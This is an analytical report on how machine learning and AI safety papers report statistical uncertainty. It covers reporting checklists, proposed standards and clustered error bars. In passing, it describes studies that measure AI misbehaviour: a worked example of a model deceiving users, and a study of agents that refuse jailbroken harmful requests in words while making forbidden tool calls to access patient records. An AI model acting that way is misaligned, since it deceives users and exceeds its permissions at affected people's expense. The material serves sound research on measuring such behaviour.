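The second kind of Yes can be correct and still leave a lot of uncertainty about the main claim. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained language models of three sizes to do machine learning research. Their main table gives the average benchmark score before and after training, with a standard deviation over three evaluation seeds, and labels both correctly. These results would support a Yes.

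For the middle-sized model, the score rose from 0.892 ± 0.037 to 0.973 ± 0.066, a gain of 0.081. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about −0.04 to 0.20. The interval for the largest model also includes zero, but the one for the smallest does not. The abstract describes the gains as "consistent and significant". "Consistent" is fair because the scores rose at all three sizes, which is better evidence than any single gain. But two of the three gains would not pass a conventional significance test on their own, and a reader who saw only the Yes answer would have no reason to suspect this.

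The answers given here for safety papers follow the guidelines, and the authors' own answers could differ. The BELLS-O comparison of content filters should get a full Yes because it reports intervals. Yu and colleagues' small benchmark on teenagers' mental health should get a No, unless the analyses in their online repository count. No would also be the safer answer for Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak attacks.

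The cost of more experiments could not justify either of those No answers. Yu and colleagues could have calculated a standard deviation from the three runs they already had, and Nguyen and colleagues already had the counts for a Wilson interval.

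## Do checklists change what papers report?

Nobody appears to have tested whether checklists make machine learning papers report error bars, intervals or significance tests more often. The largest study of AI conferences covered other kinds of documentation, such as shared code, and found no general effect. A smaller comparison of language processing papers found increases on most items, including summary statistics, but its "before" and "after" figures come from different kinds of evidence. In biomedicine, reporting hardly changed when a journal merely asked for a checklist, and improved more at journals whose editors required one.

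### Trends at five AI conferences

Coakley and colleagues tracked seven items in 52,328 empirical papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The items were pseudocode, open code, open datasets, dataset splits, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. Documentation improved a great deal, with the share of papers that had both open code and open data rising from 11% to 64%. But the improvement began before any of these conferences had a checklist, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix any effect of the checklists with changes that were already under way.

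Coakley and colleagues therefore compared rates of change. For each item at each conference, they fitted one straight line to the yearly percentages before the checklist and another to those after it. If the checklist helped, they expected the later line to be steeper. These are some of the slopes, in percentage points per year:

| Item and conference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, NeurIPS | 0.81 | 11.74 |
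| Hardware, ICML | 1.56 | 7.35 |
| Experimental settings, NeurIPS | −0.80 | 3.06 |
| Open code, NeurIPS | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| Open datasets, AAAI | 4.66 | 1.11 |
| Dataset splits, IJCAI | 3.91 | −2.24 |

The slope increased in 15 of the 35 comparisons. If increases and decreases were equally likely, there would be 15 or more increases 84% of the time (p = 0.84), so the result gives no sign of a general effect.

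The conferences didn't all ask about every item. According to Coakley and colleagues, their checklists or guidelines covered 26 of the 35 combinations. The slope increased in 12 of those 26 (46%) and in 3 of the other 9 (33%). We would expect a difference in this direction if checklists had an effect, but chance could also produce it.

The test could also miss a real effect. It gives the jump in hardware reporting at NeurIPS the same weight as a tiny change for open datasets at ICLR, from −0.38 to −0.01. It also can't detect a one-time increase. If reporting of an item rises by 5 points a year both before and after the checklist arrives, but jumps by 15 points when it does, the two slopes are equal even though the checklist has permanently raised reporting. Some items also had little room to grow. Across all five conferences, the use of open datasets rose by 3.48 points a year before 2019,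 and at that rate it would have passed 100% by 2024.

ICML's later slope is based on only two years, 2023 and 2024, and ICLR introduced only an optional statement. The results from NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, are more encouraging. Its slope increased for five of the seven items, though five or more increases would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

Hardware reporting is the best case for a checklist effect. A slope of 11.74 points per year adds up to almost 59 points between 2019 and 2024. The slope increased at all five conferences, but by far the most at NeurIPS and ICML, which adapted its guidelines from NeurIPS. Authors can describe their hardware in one sentence without running anything. Error bars often take more work, so a checklist that improves hardware reporting might improve the reporting of error bars much less.

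Coding errors are unlikely to explain the jump in hardware reporting. Coakley and colleagues labeled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand, and their language model's hardware labels matched the hand labels for 97.5% of them. Agreement was lower for experimental settings, at 80%.

A harder problem is that authors may prefer or avoid a conference because of its requirements. Coakley and colleagues raise this problem but couldn't control for it. If careful authors moved to NeurIPS, its papers would improve even if no one changed their habits. A checklist's effect could also spread to other conferences, which would make it harder to detect. Authors who add details for NeurIPS and later send the same paper to ICLR will probably leave those details in.

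The study is relevant to uncertainty reporting only by analogy, because none of the seven items is an error bar, an interval or a significance test. It also excludes the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track, where many safety benchmarks would appear.

### Before and after at language processing conferences

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the language processing checklist, provided a baseline from before the checklist existed. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018 and recorded which of ten items each one contained. Only 10% of the papers reported a distribution of scores. Magnusson and colleagues compared these figures with the checklist answers for accepted papers from 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten items, including summary statistics, were more common after the checklist.

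The earlier and later figures are hard to compare because readers checked the papers for the first set, while authors reported on their own papers for the second. Suppose 30% of papers contained an item both before and after the checklist. If one in seven authors whose papers lacked it answered Yes anyway, the figure would rise to 40% even though no more papers contained the item.

False answers alone probably don't explain the rise in summary statistics. Authors answered Yes to that item for at least about a third of all submissions. For the true share to be only 10%, about 70% of those Yes answers would have to be false, but at NeurIPS at most 28.5% of Yes answers about code were false.

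A change in definition more plausibly explains the rise. The looser wording of the item accepted a mean alone, which is not a distribution of scores, and the 27.3-point gap between the two wordings at EMNLP is about as large as the rise. The baseline is also imprecise, because 5 papers out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%.

Another difference between the samples could instead hide part of a real increase. The 2018 sample contained only papers with experimental results, but the later one included papers to which some items didn't apply. This makes the earlier rates look higher by comparison.

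Even if the increase is real, Magnusson and colleagues can't rule out causes other than the checklist, because they didn't compare these conferences with any that lacked one. They found little change across the four conferences they studied, and suggest that reporting stagnated after an initial improvement. But those conferences span only about a year.

Reading 2021 papers with the form used for the 2018 papers would remove the main problem. About 60 papers from each year would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%.

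### Controlled studies in biomedicine

Biomedical researchers have tested a checklist in a randomized trial. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. Staff told authors in one group to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where each item appeared. The other manuscripts went through the usual process. The journal accepted 672 papers, and trained readers scored them on 38 items without knowing which group each paper was in.

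No paper in either group met all of the requirements. Only one item improved significantly. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers adequately described how the animals were kept, compared with 52.1% in the other group. Authors in the checklist group completed the checklist for 301 of the 332 papers the journal accepted, but nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

One ARRIVE item requires a measure of precision, such as a standard error or confidence interval, with each result. In the trial, 80.9% of papers in the checklist group met this requirement, compared with 78.6% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 9 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, at least where most authors already report precision.

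The checklist may still have had a small general effect in the trial. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 items and lower on 6, and its median share of items reported was 39.5%, against 36.8% in the other group. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the items aren't independent, since a careful author will tend to do well on many of them.

The checklist at the Nature journals was more successful. From May 2013, researchers had to complete it while revising life sciences manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 443 articles from these journals with 436 articles on similar topics from other publishers, before and after that date. The main outcome was whether animal studies covered whichever of four items were relevant: random assignment, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals received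 the treatment), sample size and excluded animals. At the Nature journals, the number that covered them all rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). At the other publishers, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

Authors could also comply by stating that they had not taken a precaution, and many did. The share of animal studies that reported blinding rose from 4.0% to 22.8%, while the share that mentioned it at all reached 63%. The checklist may therefore have improved how openly papers described their methods more than it improved the methods themselves.

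The results for uncertainty were less clear. Among animal studies in the Nature journals, the share with defined error bars rose from 87.8% to 92.3%, and the share reporting measures of variation rose from 78.1% to 80.8%. Neither change was significant. At the other journals, both shares fell. Subtracting the changes there from those at the Nature journals gives estimated effects of about 8 and 10 points, but both 95% intervals include zero and extend to around 20 points. Reporting improved more for simpler details, such as exact sample sizes, which 46% of animal studies gave before and 69% gave after.

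*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no checklist, and found a similar pattern. Between 2013 and 2015, reporting of randomization, blinding and sample size improved more at *Nature* than at *Cell*. Reporting of statistical items, such as definitions of error bars, did not change significantly at *Nature*. The study covered only 20 papers from each journal in each year, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

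Enforcement may explain why the checklist seemed to work at the Nature journals but not at PLOS ONE. Authors revising a paper for a prestigious journal have a strong reason to do what its editors want. At PLOS ONE, manuscripts moved on to review even if the authors ignored two requests for the checklist. But nobody assigned papers to the Nature journals at random, and their editors and reviewers may have started paying more attention to reporting at the same time.

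A checklist could also have a larger effect in machine learning, where most papers in the available counts have no error bars. Most of the biomedical papers already had them, which left little room for improvement.

### Three ways a checklist could work

A checklist could remind authors of something they had forgotten, or make them expect criticism from reviewers. Authors could also tick the box and leave the paper as it was. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

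| Effect | Papers at submission | Changes during review | Authors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | more uncertainty reporting, mainly where it is cheap | few | mostly accurate |
| Pressure from reviewers | more uncertainty reporting, if authors expect reviewers to check | authors add missing error bars | mostly accurate, because reviewers check them |
| Box ticked without change | no improvement | none | more Yes answers than the papers support |

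The increases in hardware details at NeurIPS and in animal care details at PLOS ONE seem to come from reminders, because authors usually have this information and only need to write it down. If checklists work mainly as reminders, the NeurIPS question should lead more authors to label their error bars or calculate a Wilson interval from counts they already have, but should have less effect on how many training runs they do.

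Pressure on authors could explain the results from the Nature journals, although there it came from editors as well as reviewers. It is probably weaker at AI conferences, since only 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 told Pineau and colleagues that the checklist answers were useful. If pressure matters, authors should respond more to a checklist when reviewers have to check the answers than when reviewers may ignore them.

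Some direct evidence of box-ticking comes from biomedicine, but the samples are tiny. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* reviewed 250 animal studies from 2018. Only three came with a reporting checklist, and the authors' claims in the checklists did not always match their papers. The article on the Nature journals cites a study of clinical trials in which the checklist matched the published paper in only one of six cases.

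*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". An auditor can confirm that a paper's checklist answer about error bars matches its contents without knowing whether the error bars come from real runs.

One author may add an interval because of a checklist question while another ticks Yes without reading it, so the average change in papers could be small even if the checklist helps some authors a lot.

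### How to isolate the effect on uncertainty reporting

A conference could run a randomized trial. Question 7 itself would be hard to test at NeurIPS, because it is in the public template and authors in a control group would already know it. The organizers could instead test a new and narrower question, such as whether the main result in the abstract has a 95% interval. They would assign authors to one of three conditions:

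- no new question
- the new question, with answers that reviewers can't see
- the new question, with answers that reviewers must check against the paper

If authors who answer the checklist question privately report more intervals than authors who aren't asked, the question works as a reminder. Any further increase when reviewers check the answers would be due to pressure. Comparing the private answers with the papers would show how many authors ticked Yes without reporting an interval.

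Authors would need to see the question months before the deadline, since a reminder on the last day leaves no time for more runs. The organizers could contact people who submitted the year before. They should put frequent coauthors in the same condition, because otherwise an author who gets the question might mention it to a colleague who doesn't.

Coders would read the papers with the checklists removed, as the readers in the ARRIVE trial did. They should include rejected papers, because the question might affect which papers are accepted. They should also compare the submitted and final versions of accepted papers to see what authors added during review. The trial would need nearly 400 papers per condition to detect a rise from 16% to 24%, as in the proposed audit of safety papers. It would need more if papers by the same authors tend to be alike.

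Without a trial, researchers could compare NeurIPS with ICLR, which has no compulsory checklist, before and after 2019. Suppose the share of papers with error bars rose from 20% to 32% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 26% at ICLR. The estimated effect of the checklist would be the difference between the two increases, 6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 1,600 papers from each conference in each period, too many to check by hand.

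A language model could do most of the coding. Coakley and colleagues estimated that feeding all 56,800 of their papers to their chosen model would cost about $222, not counting its output. For error bars, the model would also have to read the figures, and people would have to check a sample of its answers from every period. If the model missed error bars in plots, and authors gradually moved them from plots to tables, the measured share of papers with error bars would rise even if the true share stayed the same.

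## What reporting standards have been proposed for behavioral safety studies?

At least six proposals address how researchers should report uncertainty in studies of model behavior. They range from checklists for benchmark papers to a code of conduct for safety research, and all are voluntary. Most call for an interval or something similar. None recommends accounting for related outputs, such as several replies to one prompt. Ignoring how such outputs are related can make an error bar little more than half as wide as it should be.

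### Checklists for benchmark papers

Yu and colleagues follow their review of 210 safety benchmarks with a checklist for people who design new ones. On uncertainty, they want designers to:

- report confidence intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds for the main measures
- report how well raters agree, whether the raters are people or language models
- measure how much scores vary across random seeds, rewordings of the prompts and versions of the judge
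- add an explicit safety margin when they draw conclusions about real-world use

They rate the first item as low effort and the others as medium. A worst-case bound is a range that holds under very weak assumptions, so it tends to be wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a common source of such bounds, gives ±13.6 points for 100 independent prompts, whatever the measured rate.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a measured failure rate as a lower bound on the rate in deployment and adding a safety margin based on expert judgment or on how much risk is tolerable. They don't say how large the margin should be. The idea comes from engineering, where structures are built to carry more than the expected load. In the same checklist, they ask study designers to record the seeds and the exact judge model, and to write "observed rate" instead of "probability" unless they have calibrated the number against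 real use.

To show how the checklist works, they applied it to AIR-Bench 2024. The benchmark met the item on rater agreement, partly met the item on seeds and rewordings, and failed the items on intervals and safety margins. Their own benchmark on teenagers' mental health would also fail the item on intervals, judging by what the paper reports.

The checklist from Bean and colleagues covers language model benchmarks of any kind. It is stricter about sample size, because designers must report the size and justify its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. They must also give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. Two other items concern human raters and subjective labels. If raters disagree about whether a reply is harmful, for example, Bean and colleagues want the scoring to reflect the disagreement instead of treating one label as correct.

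Their worked example, which covers the school math problems in GSM8K, is more lenient than the checklist. They accept the sample size because GSM8K's creators deliberately wrote diverse questions. That diversity is a good reason to trust the test's coverage, but it doesn't establish how small a difference the test could detect. They also accept standard deviations over several runs, which don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

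Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. They recommend including the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. A reader could then at least tell whether a team had a reason for leaving out intervals or never considered them.

### Standards for company reports and public results

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. The standard covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. These benchmarks measure what a model can do more than what it tends to do, but most of the criteria would also suit behavioral studies. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

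Each criterion has a minimum and a requirement for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a suitable measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval, with the confidence level stated. Full credit also requires the number of runs. Other criteria cover the number of test items, agreement between human graders, and comparisons of an automated grader with people or another automated grader. If a company compares its model with human experts, full credit requires uncertainty measures for the experts' scores as well.

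Reporting the number of runs is especially useful here because McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum score to be informative as well as the mean. A single dangerous answer may matter more than the average one. But a reader can't interpret a maximum without knowing how many runs it comes from.

The sample text reports a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, but this interval seems to cover only reruns of the same questions. Another invented example gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. With ten runs, two standard errors would be 5.2 points, which matches the half-width of the interval. A company could therefore follow the sample text and earn full credit without indicating how the score would change with other questions.

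McCaslin and colleagues call this standard version 1 and plan to update it. They designed it so outsiders could also use it to grade published reports. Whether companies have adopted it is unconfirmed.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) are less demanding in *Evaluation Cards*, where no field is compulsory. They argue that researchers rarely adopt new forms they must fill in by hand, so they built a system that collects existing results automatically and flags what is missing. It has more than 100,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds. The framework behind the cards, which draws on 52 papers and 12 interviews, includes preregistration and differences between runs, but the system leaves preregistration to existing registries. It is unconfirmed whether a card has a field for confidence intervals.

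The system found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the temperature (which controls how random the replies are). For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organization had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These disagreements can reveal the effect of different test setups, which an interval from a single setup leaves out. Some may also be due to chance, and readers would need intervals to tell.

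### Proposals for whole studies

Navaie proposed a code of eight principles and supported it with two small audits of alignment papers, which supplied some of the only counts in that field. Three of the principles concern the strength of evidence. Under these, researchers should preregister their hypotheses (record them publicly before collecting data), match the strength of each claim to measured support such as effect sizes or credible intervals, and keep a register of what remains uncertain.

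The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Researchers doing early conceptual work need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple register. Empirical claims require preregistration or an analysis plan. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk also require adversarial testing or an independent replication, and claims that would justify deploying a model must follow all eight principles.

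The scoring rules are looser than the principles on this point. To get full marks for matching claims to evidence, a paper needs clear measures and baselines, enough experimental detail, and at least one robustness check. Intervals aren't among these requirements, so a paper without one could still get full marks. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that is ready to apply but hasn't yet been shown to improve research. He suggests trying it with a journal, funder or laboratory and comparing the results with a control group.

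*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specialized proposal for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do something harmful. It recommends comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Its main measure is the average performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 5 means that people perform five times as well on average with the model.

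Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they propose that studies have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, instead of the customary 80%. If 2% of people succeed at a task alone, a study designed to detect a rise to 10% would need roughly 225 people per group for 95% power and roughly 140 for 80%.

They also want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values when they make many comparisons, because a strict correction can hide a real risk. If a study finds no significant effect, researchers should run an equivalence test before calling the model safe. They decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as harmless, and they can claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. This usually means that the whole 90% interval for the effect must lie inside the chosen limits. A small study will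 normally fail the test because its interval is too wide.

The ratio needs more caution than Vaccaro and colleagues give it. They treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people can't do the task at all without the model, as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. But if the true success rate without help is 2%, a group of 50 people will record no successes 36% of the time, and the flag would then be raised by chance. Even with one success in 50 without the model and five in 50 with it, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 41.

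In a position paper, Vaccaro and colleagues also call for preregistration. Because the preregistered details could help attackers, they propose that national AI safety institutes host a confidential registry.

### What each proposal requires

*Evaluation Cards* is absent from this table because it has no compulsory fields. "None" means that the proposal has no specific requirement.

| Item | Yu and colleagues | Bean and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | Navaie | Vaccaro and colleagues |
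|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | none | size, with its power justified | number of test items | none | 95% power for the smallest effect of concern |
| Runs | variation over seeds | none | number of runs, for full credit | none | none |
| Interval method | interval, standard error or bound; method left open | uncertainty for primary scores; method left open | interval or standard error; method left open | intervals named in the principle, absent from the scoring rule | intervals with effect sizes; method left open |
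| Dependence between outputs | none | none | none | none | none |
| Judge error | agreement between raters; variation over judge versions | check of automated answer parsing | agreement between graders; check of automated grader | none | none |
| Multiple comparisons | none | none | none | none | raw and corrected p-values |
| Preregistration | none | none | whether authors registered what would disprove their conclusions | yes, or an analysis plan, for empirical claims | yes |

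The five proposals partly complement each other, and a team that followed all of them would cover every row except dependence. But they let researchers choose how to calculate intervals, and the most familiar method gives the wrong interval for small tests or repeated outputs.

### Standard errors, clusters and small samples

Miller's advice on error bars, which Bean and colleagues cite in support of their checklist, starts from the score of each question. If there are n questions with scores s₁ to sₙ and an average of s̄, the standard error of the average is

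SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The formula works for partial credit as well as right-or-wrong scoring. If the model answered each question several times, the researcher first averages the scores for each question and then applies the formula to those averages.

It assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. A reading test may have ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster and adding a term to the standard error:

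SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On some popular benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones.

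Researchers normally use both formulas with the textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, averages of many independent measurements follow a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues object to using this interval on small tests, and their objection applies especially to specialized tests with expensive questions.

When misbehavior is rare, the textbook "95%" interval can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Suppose a model misbehaves at a true rate of 2% and many teams each test it on 100 independent prompts. The interval would contain the true rate for only about 87% of the teams. Most of the intervals that miss the true rate come from the 13% of teams that see no misbehavior.

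Bowyer and colleagues' alternatives include the Wilson interval, which would contain the true rate for about 95% of these teams. The Clopper–Pearson interval would do so for about 98%. It guarantees at least the stated coverage, so it is usually wider than necessary, but the extra width is reasonable in a safety test.

They also recommend Bayesian intervals. A researcher starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data. For 0 of 100, this gives a 95% range of about 0.03% to 3.6%, close to the Wilson result. The Bayesian approach extends more naturally to clusters of related questions, because the researcher can give each cluster its own rate and estimate how much the rates vary. This is useful when there are few clusters, because clustered standard errors also depend on the central limit theorem, which in this case requires a large number of clusters.

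The two pieces of advice are mostly compatible. Miller's formulas are simple and work well with thousands of questions, while a Wilson, Clopper–Pearson or Bayesian interval is safer with a hundred independent prompts and a rate near zero. But Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals don't account for related outputs if the researcher uses the total number of outputs as the sample size.

### A worked example: 500 outputs from 100 scenarios

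A team writes 100 scenarios designed to get a model to deceive its user and collects five outputs for each. The model does so in 100 of the 500 outputs, or 20%.

If the team treats the outputs as independent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is 20% ± 3.5 points. But some scenarios elicit misbehavior more often than others, so outputs from the same scenario tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, a model that misbehaves in one output for a scenario has a 60% chance of misbehaving in another output for that scenario, compared with 20% overall.

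Kaur's correction for prompts from one template also applies here. With five outputs per scenario, the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, a factor known as the design effect. The 500 outputs therefore carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √3 to 3.1 points, and the interval around the 20% estimate becomes 13.9% to 26.1%.

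The team can get this result without estimating the correlation. It can calculate the misbehavior rate for each scenario (0%, 20%, 40% and so on), take the standard deviation of those 100 rates, and divide by √100. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 31 points, which again gives a standard error of 3.1 points. A Wilson interval based on 167 outputs runs from 14.6% to 26.7%, so the choice between the two methods matters much less here than accounting for dependence.

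The wider interval can change a conclusion. If a second model misbehaved in 28% of 500 outputs from 100 other scenarios, a test comparing the two models that treated outputs as independent would give a p-value of about 0.003. With a design effect of 3 for both models, the p-value would be about 0.09.

It also affects how the team should spend its budget. With the same correlation, collecting unlimited outputs from these 100 scenarios would narrow the range only from ±6.1 to ±5.5. Writing 500 scenarios and collecting one output for each would narrow it to ±3.5, though good scenarios take longer to write than outputs take to generate.

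The team's methods statement might read:

> We tested the model on 100 scenarios and sampled five outputs for each. It misbehaved in 100 of 500 outputs (20.0%, 95% confidence interval 13.9% to 26.1%). We clustered the standard error by scenario because outputs from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The interval accounts for the choice of scenarios and chance in the outputs, but not for other wordings or mistakes by the judge. We chose 100 scenarios in advance to keep the interval within ±10 points for any misbehavior rate and any correlation between outputs from the same scenario.

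This study does well on most rows of the table. It gives the sample size and justifies it by precision instead of power, which makes sense because the study estimates one rate and compares nothing. It also states the number of outputs per scenario and the interval method, and it deals with dependence, which none of the proposals requires. Multiple comparisons don't arise. The study falls short on preregistration because the team says it made the decision in advance but doesn't point to a public record.

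The statement also mentions the judge's mistakes without measuring them, so it would fail the items on judge agreement from Yu and colleagues and from McCaslin and colleagues. The team could measure them by having people label a random sample of outputs. If the judge misses 10% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs, the corrected rate is (20 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 19.5%, and the corrected interval is 12.5% to 26.6%. The interval should be slightly wider still, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this rate, but they would not if misbehavior were rare.

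### "Mind the GAP": a study with thorough reporting

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) come close to meeting every requirement in the table. In *Mind the GAP*, they tested whether AI agents refuse a harmful request in words while carrying it out through a tool, for example by looking up patient records they have no permission to see. They gave six models the same jailbreak scenarios under three kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives): one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. The experiment produced 17,420 usable results in February 2026 and cost about $120.

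Cartagena and Teixeira's main measure is the share of interactions in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call, and they give each share an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For GPT-5.2, the share was 31% under the neutral prompt (interval 27% to 34%), 73% under the safety prompt, and 16% under the tool-encouraging prompt. The latter two figures fall well outside the neutral prompt's interval. Jailbreak researchers face the same problem when success rates depend on the setup, and the simplest remedy is to publish a rate for every configuration tested, as Cartagena and Teixeira did. Yu and colleagues' item on rewordings and judge versions also supports this approach.

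Cartagena and Teixeira compared three prompts in pairs for each of six models, making 18 comparisons. To limit false alarms, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here giving about 0.0028. All 18 comparisons passed the usual threshold, and 16 passed the stricter one. The paper also gives the raw p-values for the other two, 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.017 for Kimi K2.5. Both concern an increase in forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use, the kind of risk that Vaccaro and colleagues fear a strict correction could hide. Cartagena and Teixeira report uncorrected p-values for further analyses, such as differences between subject areas, and label those analyses exploratory.

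Cartagena and Teixeira are also careful in interpreting a null result. They checked whether software that blocks forbidden calls also deters models from attempting them. No model showed a significant difference, and the largest observed difference was 4.5 points. They report that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 10 to 13 points, and that a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. An equivalence test would have supported this caution, because the 90% interval for the model with the largest difference extends to about 11 points, so the data couldn't rule out an effect of 10 points.

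Cartagena and Teixeira also acknowledge that their results are not independent. They ran each configuration three times, and the three runs tend to agree. Their significance test ignores this agreement, so it underestimates the standard error. As a check, they repeated the comparisons 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run per configuration. Thirteen of the 16 results remained significant, including all six comparisons between the neutral and safety prompts.

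The check addresses only part of the problem. Each percentage for a model and system prompt is based on about 756 outputs from only 42 scenarios. Every scenario appears 18 times, once for each combination of two wordings, three monitoring modes and three runs. If outputs from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, as in the worked example, the design effect would be 9.5, and the margin of error on GPT-5.2's 31% would be about ±10 points instead of ±3. The real correlation could be lower. The 42 scenarios are also related to each other, because the same seven types recur in six subject areas.

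This affects single rates more than comparisons between prompts. All three prompts used the same scenarios, so an unusually tempting scenario raises the number of forbidden calls under all three, and much of that variation cancels when one rate is subtracted from another. The main finding, that the system prompt has a large effect, is therefore better supported than any single percentage.

Cartagena and Teixeira examine judge error unusually thoroughly. They use fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide whether a tool call was forbidden. On 3,887 interactions with legitimate requests, these rules wrongly flagged 3.8% overall and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Cartagena and Teixeira calculate that correcting for these errors could raise DeepSeek's share of interactions without a forbidden call under the neutral prompt from 21% to as much as 35%, far above its interval of 18% to 24%.

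The clearest gap is preregistration. Cartagena and Teixeira describe the 18 comparisons as planned but don't appear to have registered the plan publicly. They published the scored results for every interaction, so another team could calculate intervals clustered by scenario without rerunning the experiment.

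## Should every paper have to report uncertainty?

The proposed standards are voluntary, and some researchers think they should stay that way. Their objections to compulsory significance tests and repeated training runs are strong, but they have a much weaker case against requiring an uncertainty interval for a measured rate of misbehavior, because calculating one takes almost no work once a team has its results.

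### Recht's case against statistical rules

Ben Recht, a computer scientist, rejects the whole approach. In his original critique of the NeurIPS checklist, he describes statistics as a set of arbitrary rules for getting approval. Recht (2025) argues in a July follow-up that machine learning developed largely without significance tests or error bars, and that researchers would have built nothing if they had followed the advice of classical statistics. He credits the field's success to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share data and code, rerun each other's work and compete on the same tests. In his view, a paper then serves as an advertisement for a piece of code, and readers don't need 90 pages of robustness checks because they can run the code and decide for themselves. He would therefore require only that researchers be open about their code, data and models.

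This describes well how researchers find better training methods, since people who try a method that doesn't work soon find out. Safety claims get less of this checking. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, someone who tries it for an afternoon will probably notice nothing. A rival team also gains little by showing that a published misbehavior rate of 3% should have been 6%.

Even when competition corrects errors, it can do so slowly. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) describes one of the highest-scoring papers at ICLR 2025, which was about a method for generating text. A labmate of Schaeffer's spent three months trying to improve on the method, then realized that almost any such method could look like the best if researchers didn't control for how much they had tuned its settings. The ICLR paper's statistical tests were also incorrect, and the paper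 misled the team behind a later paper that won an award at NeurIPS. The case is also evidence against requiring statistical tests, because the ICLR paper's tests gave readers false confidence.

Recht was replying to the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who complains in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) that authors make a few comparisons and then present their method as generally superior. She asks opponents of error bars for "the alternative advice for toning down the hype", though she doesn't think significance tests are the answer. Openness only partly addresses her concern, because it helps other researchers catch an exaggerated claim later but doesn't show the first readers how uncertain the result is.

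The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a middle position in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). He calls the NeurIPS checklist "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape" but argues that one committee's bad advice doesn't make statistics arbitrary. He shares Recht's dislike of rules meant to speed up research, but makes an exception: "you can tell us what to do for safety or public policy reasons". Recht quotes this passage and strongly agrees, though he still proposes only the one requirement. The two therefore disagree less about safety studies than the tone of the debate suggests.

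Hullman has since argued, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (June 2026), that habits such as preregistration are useful prompts for thought but have odd effects as universal requirements, because authors shift their attention to satisfying them. A rule requiring significant results would be especially easy to game, so it is safer to require an interval, as long as reviewers don't punish authors for a wide one.

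### The cost of repeated experiments

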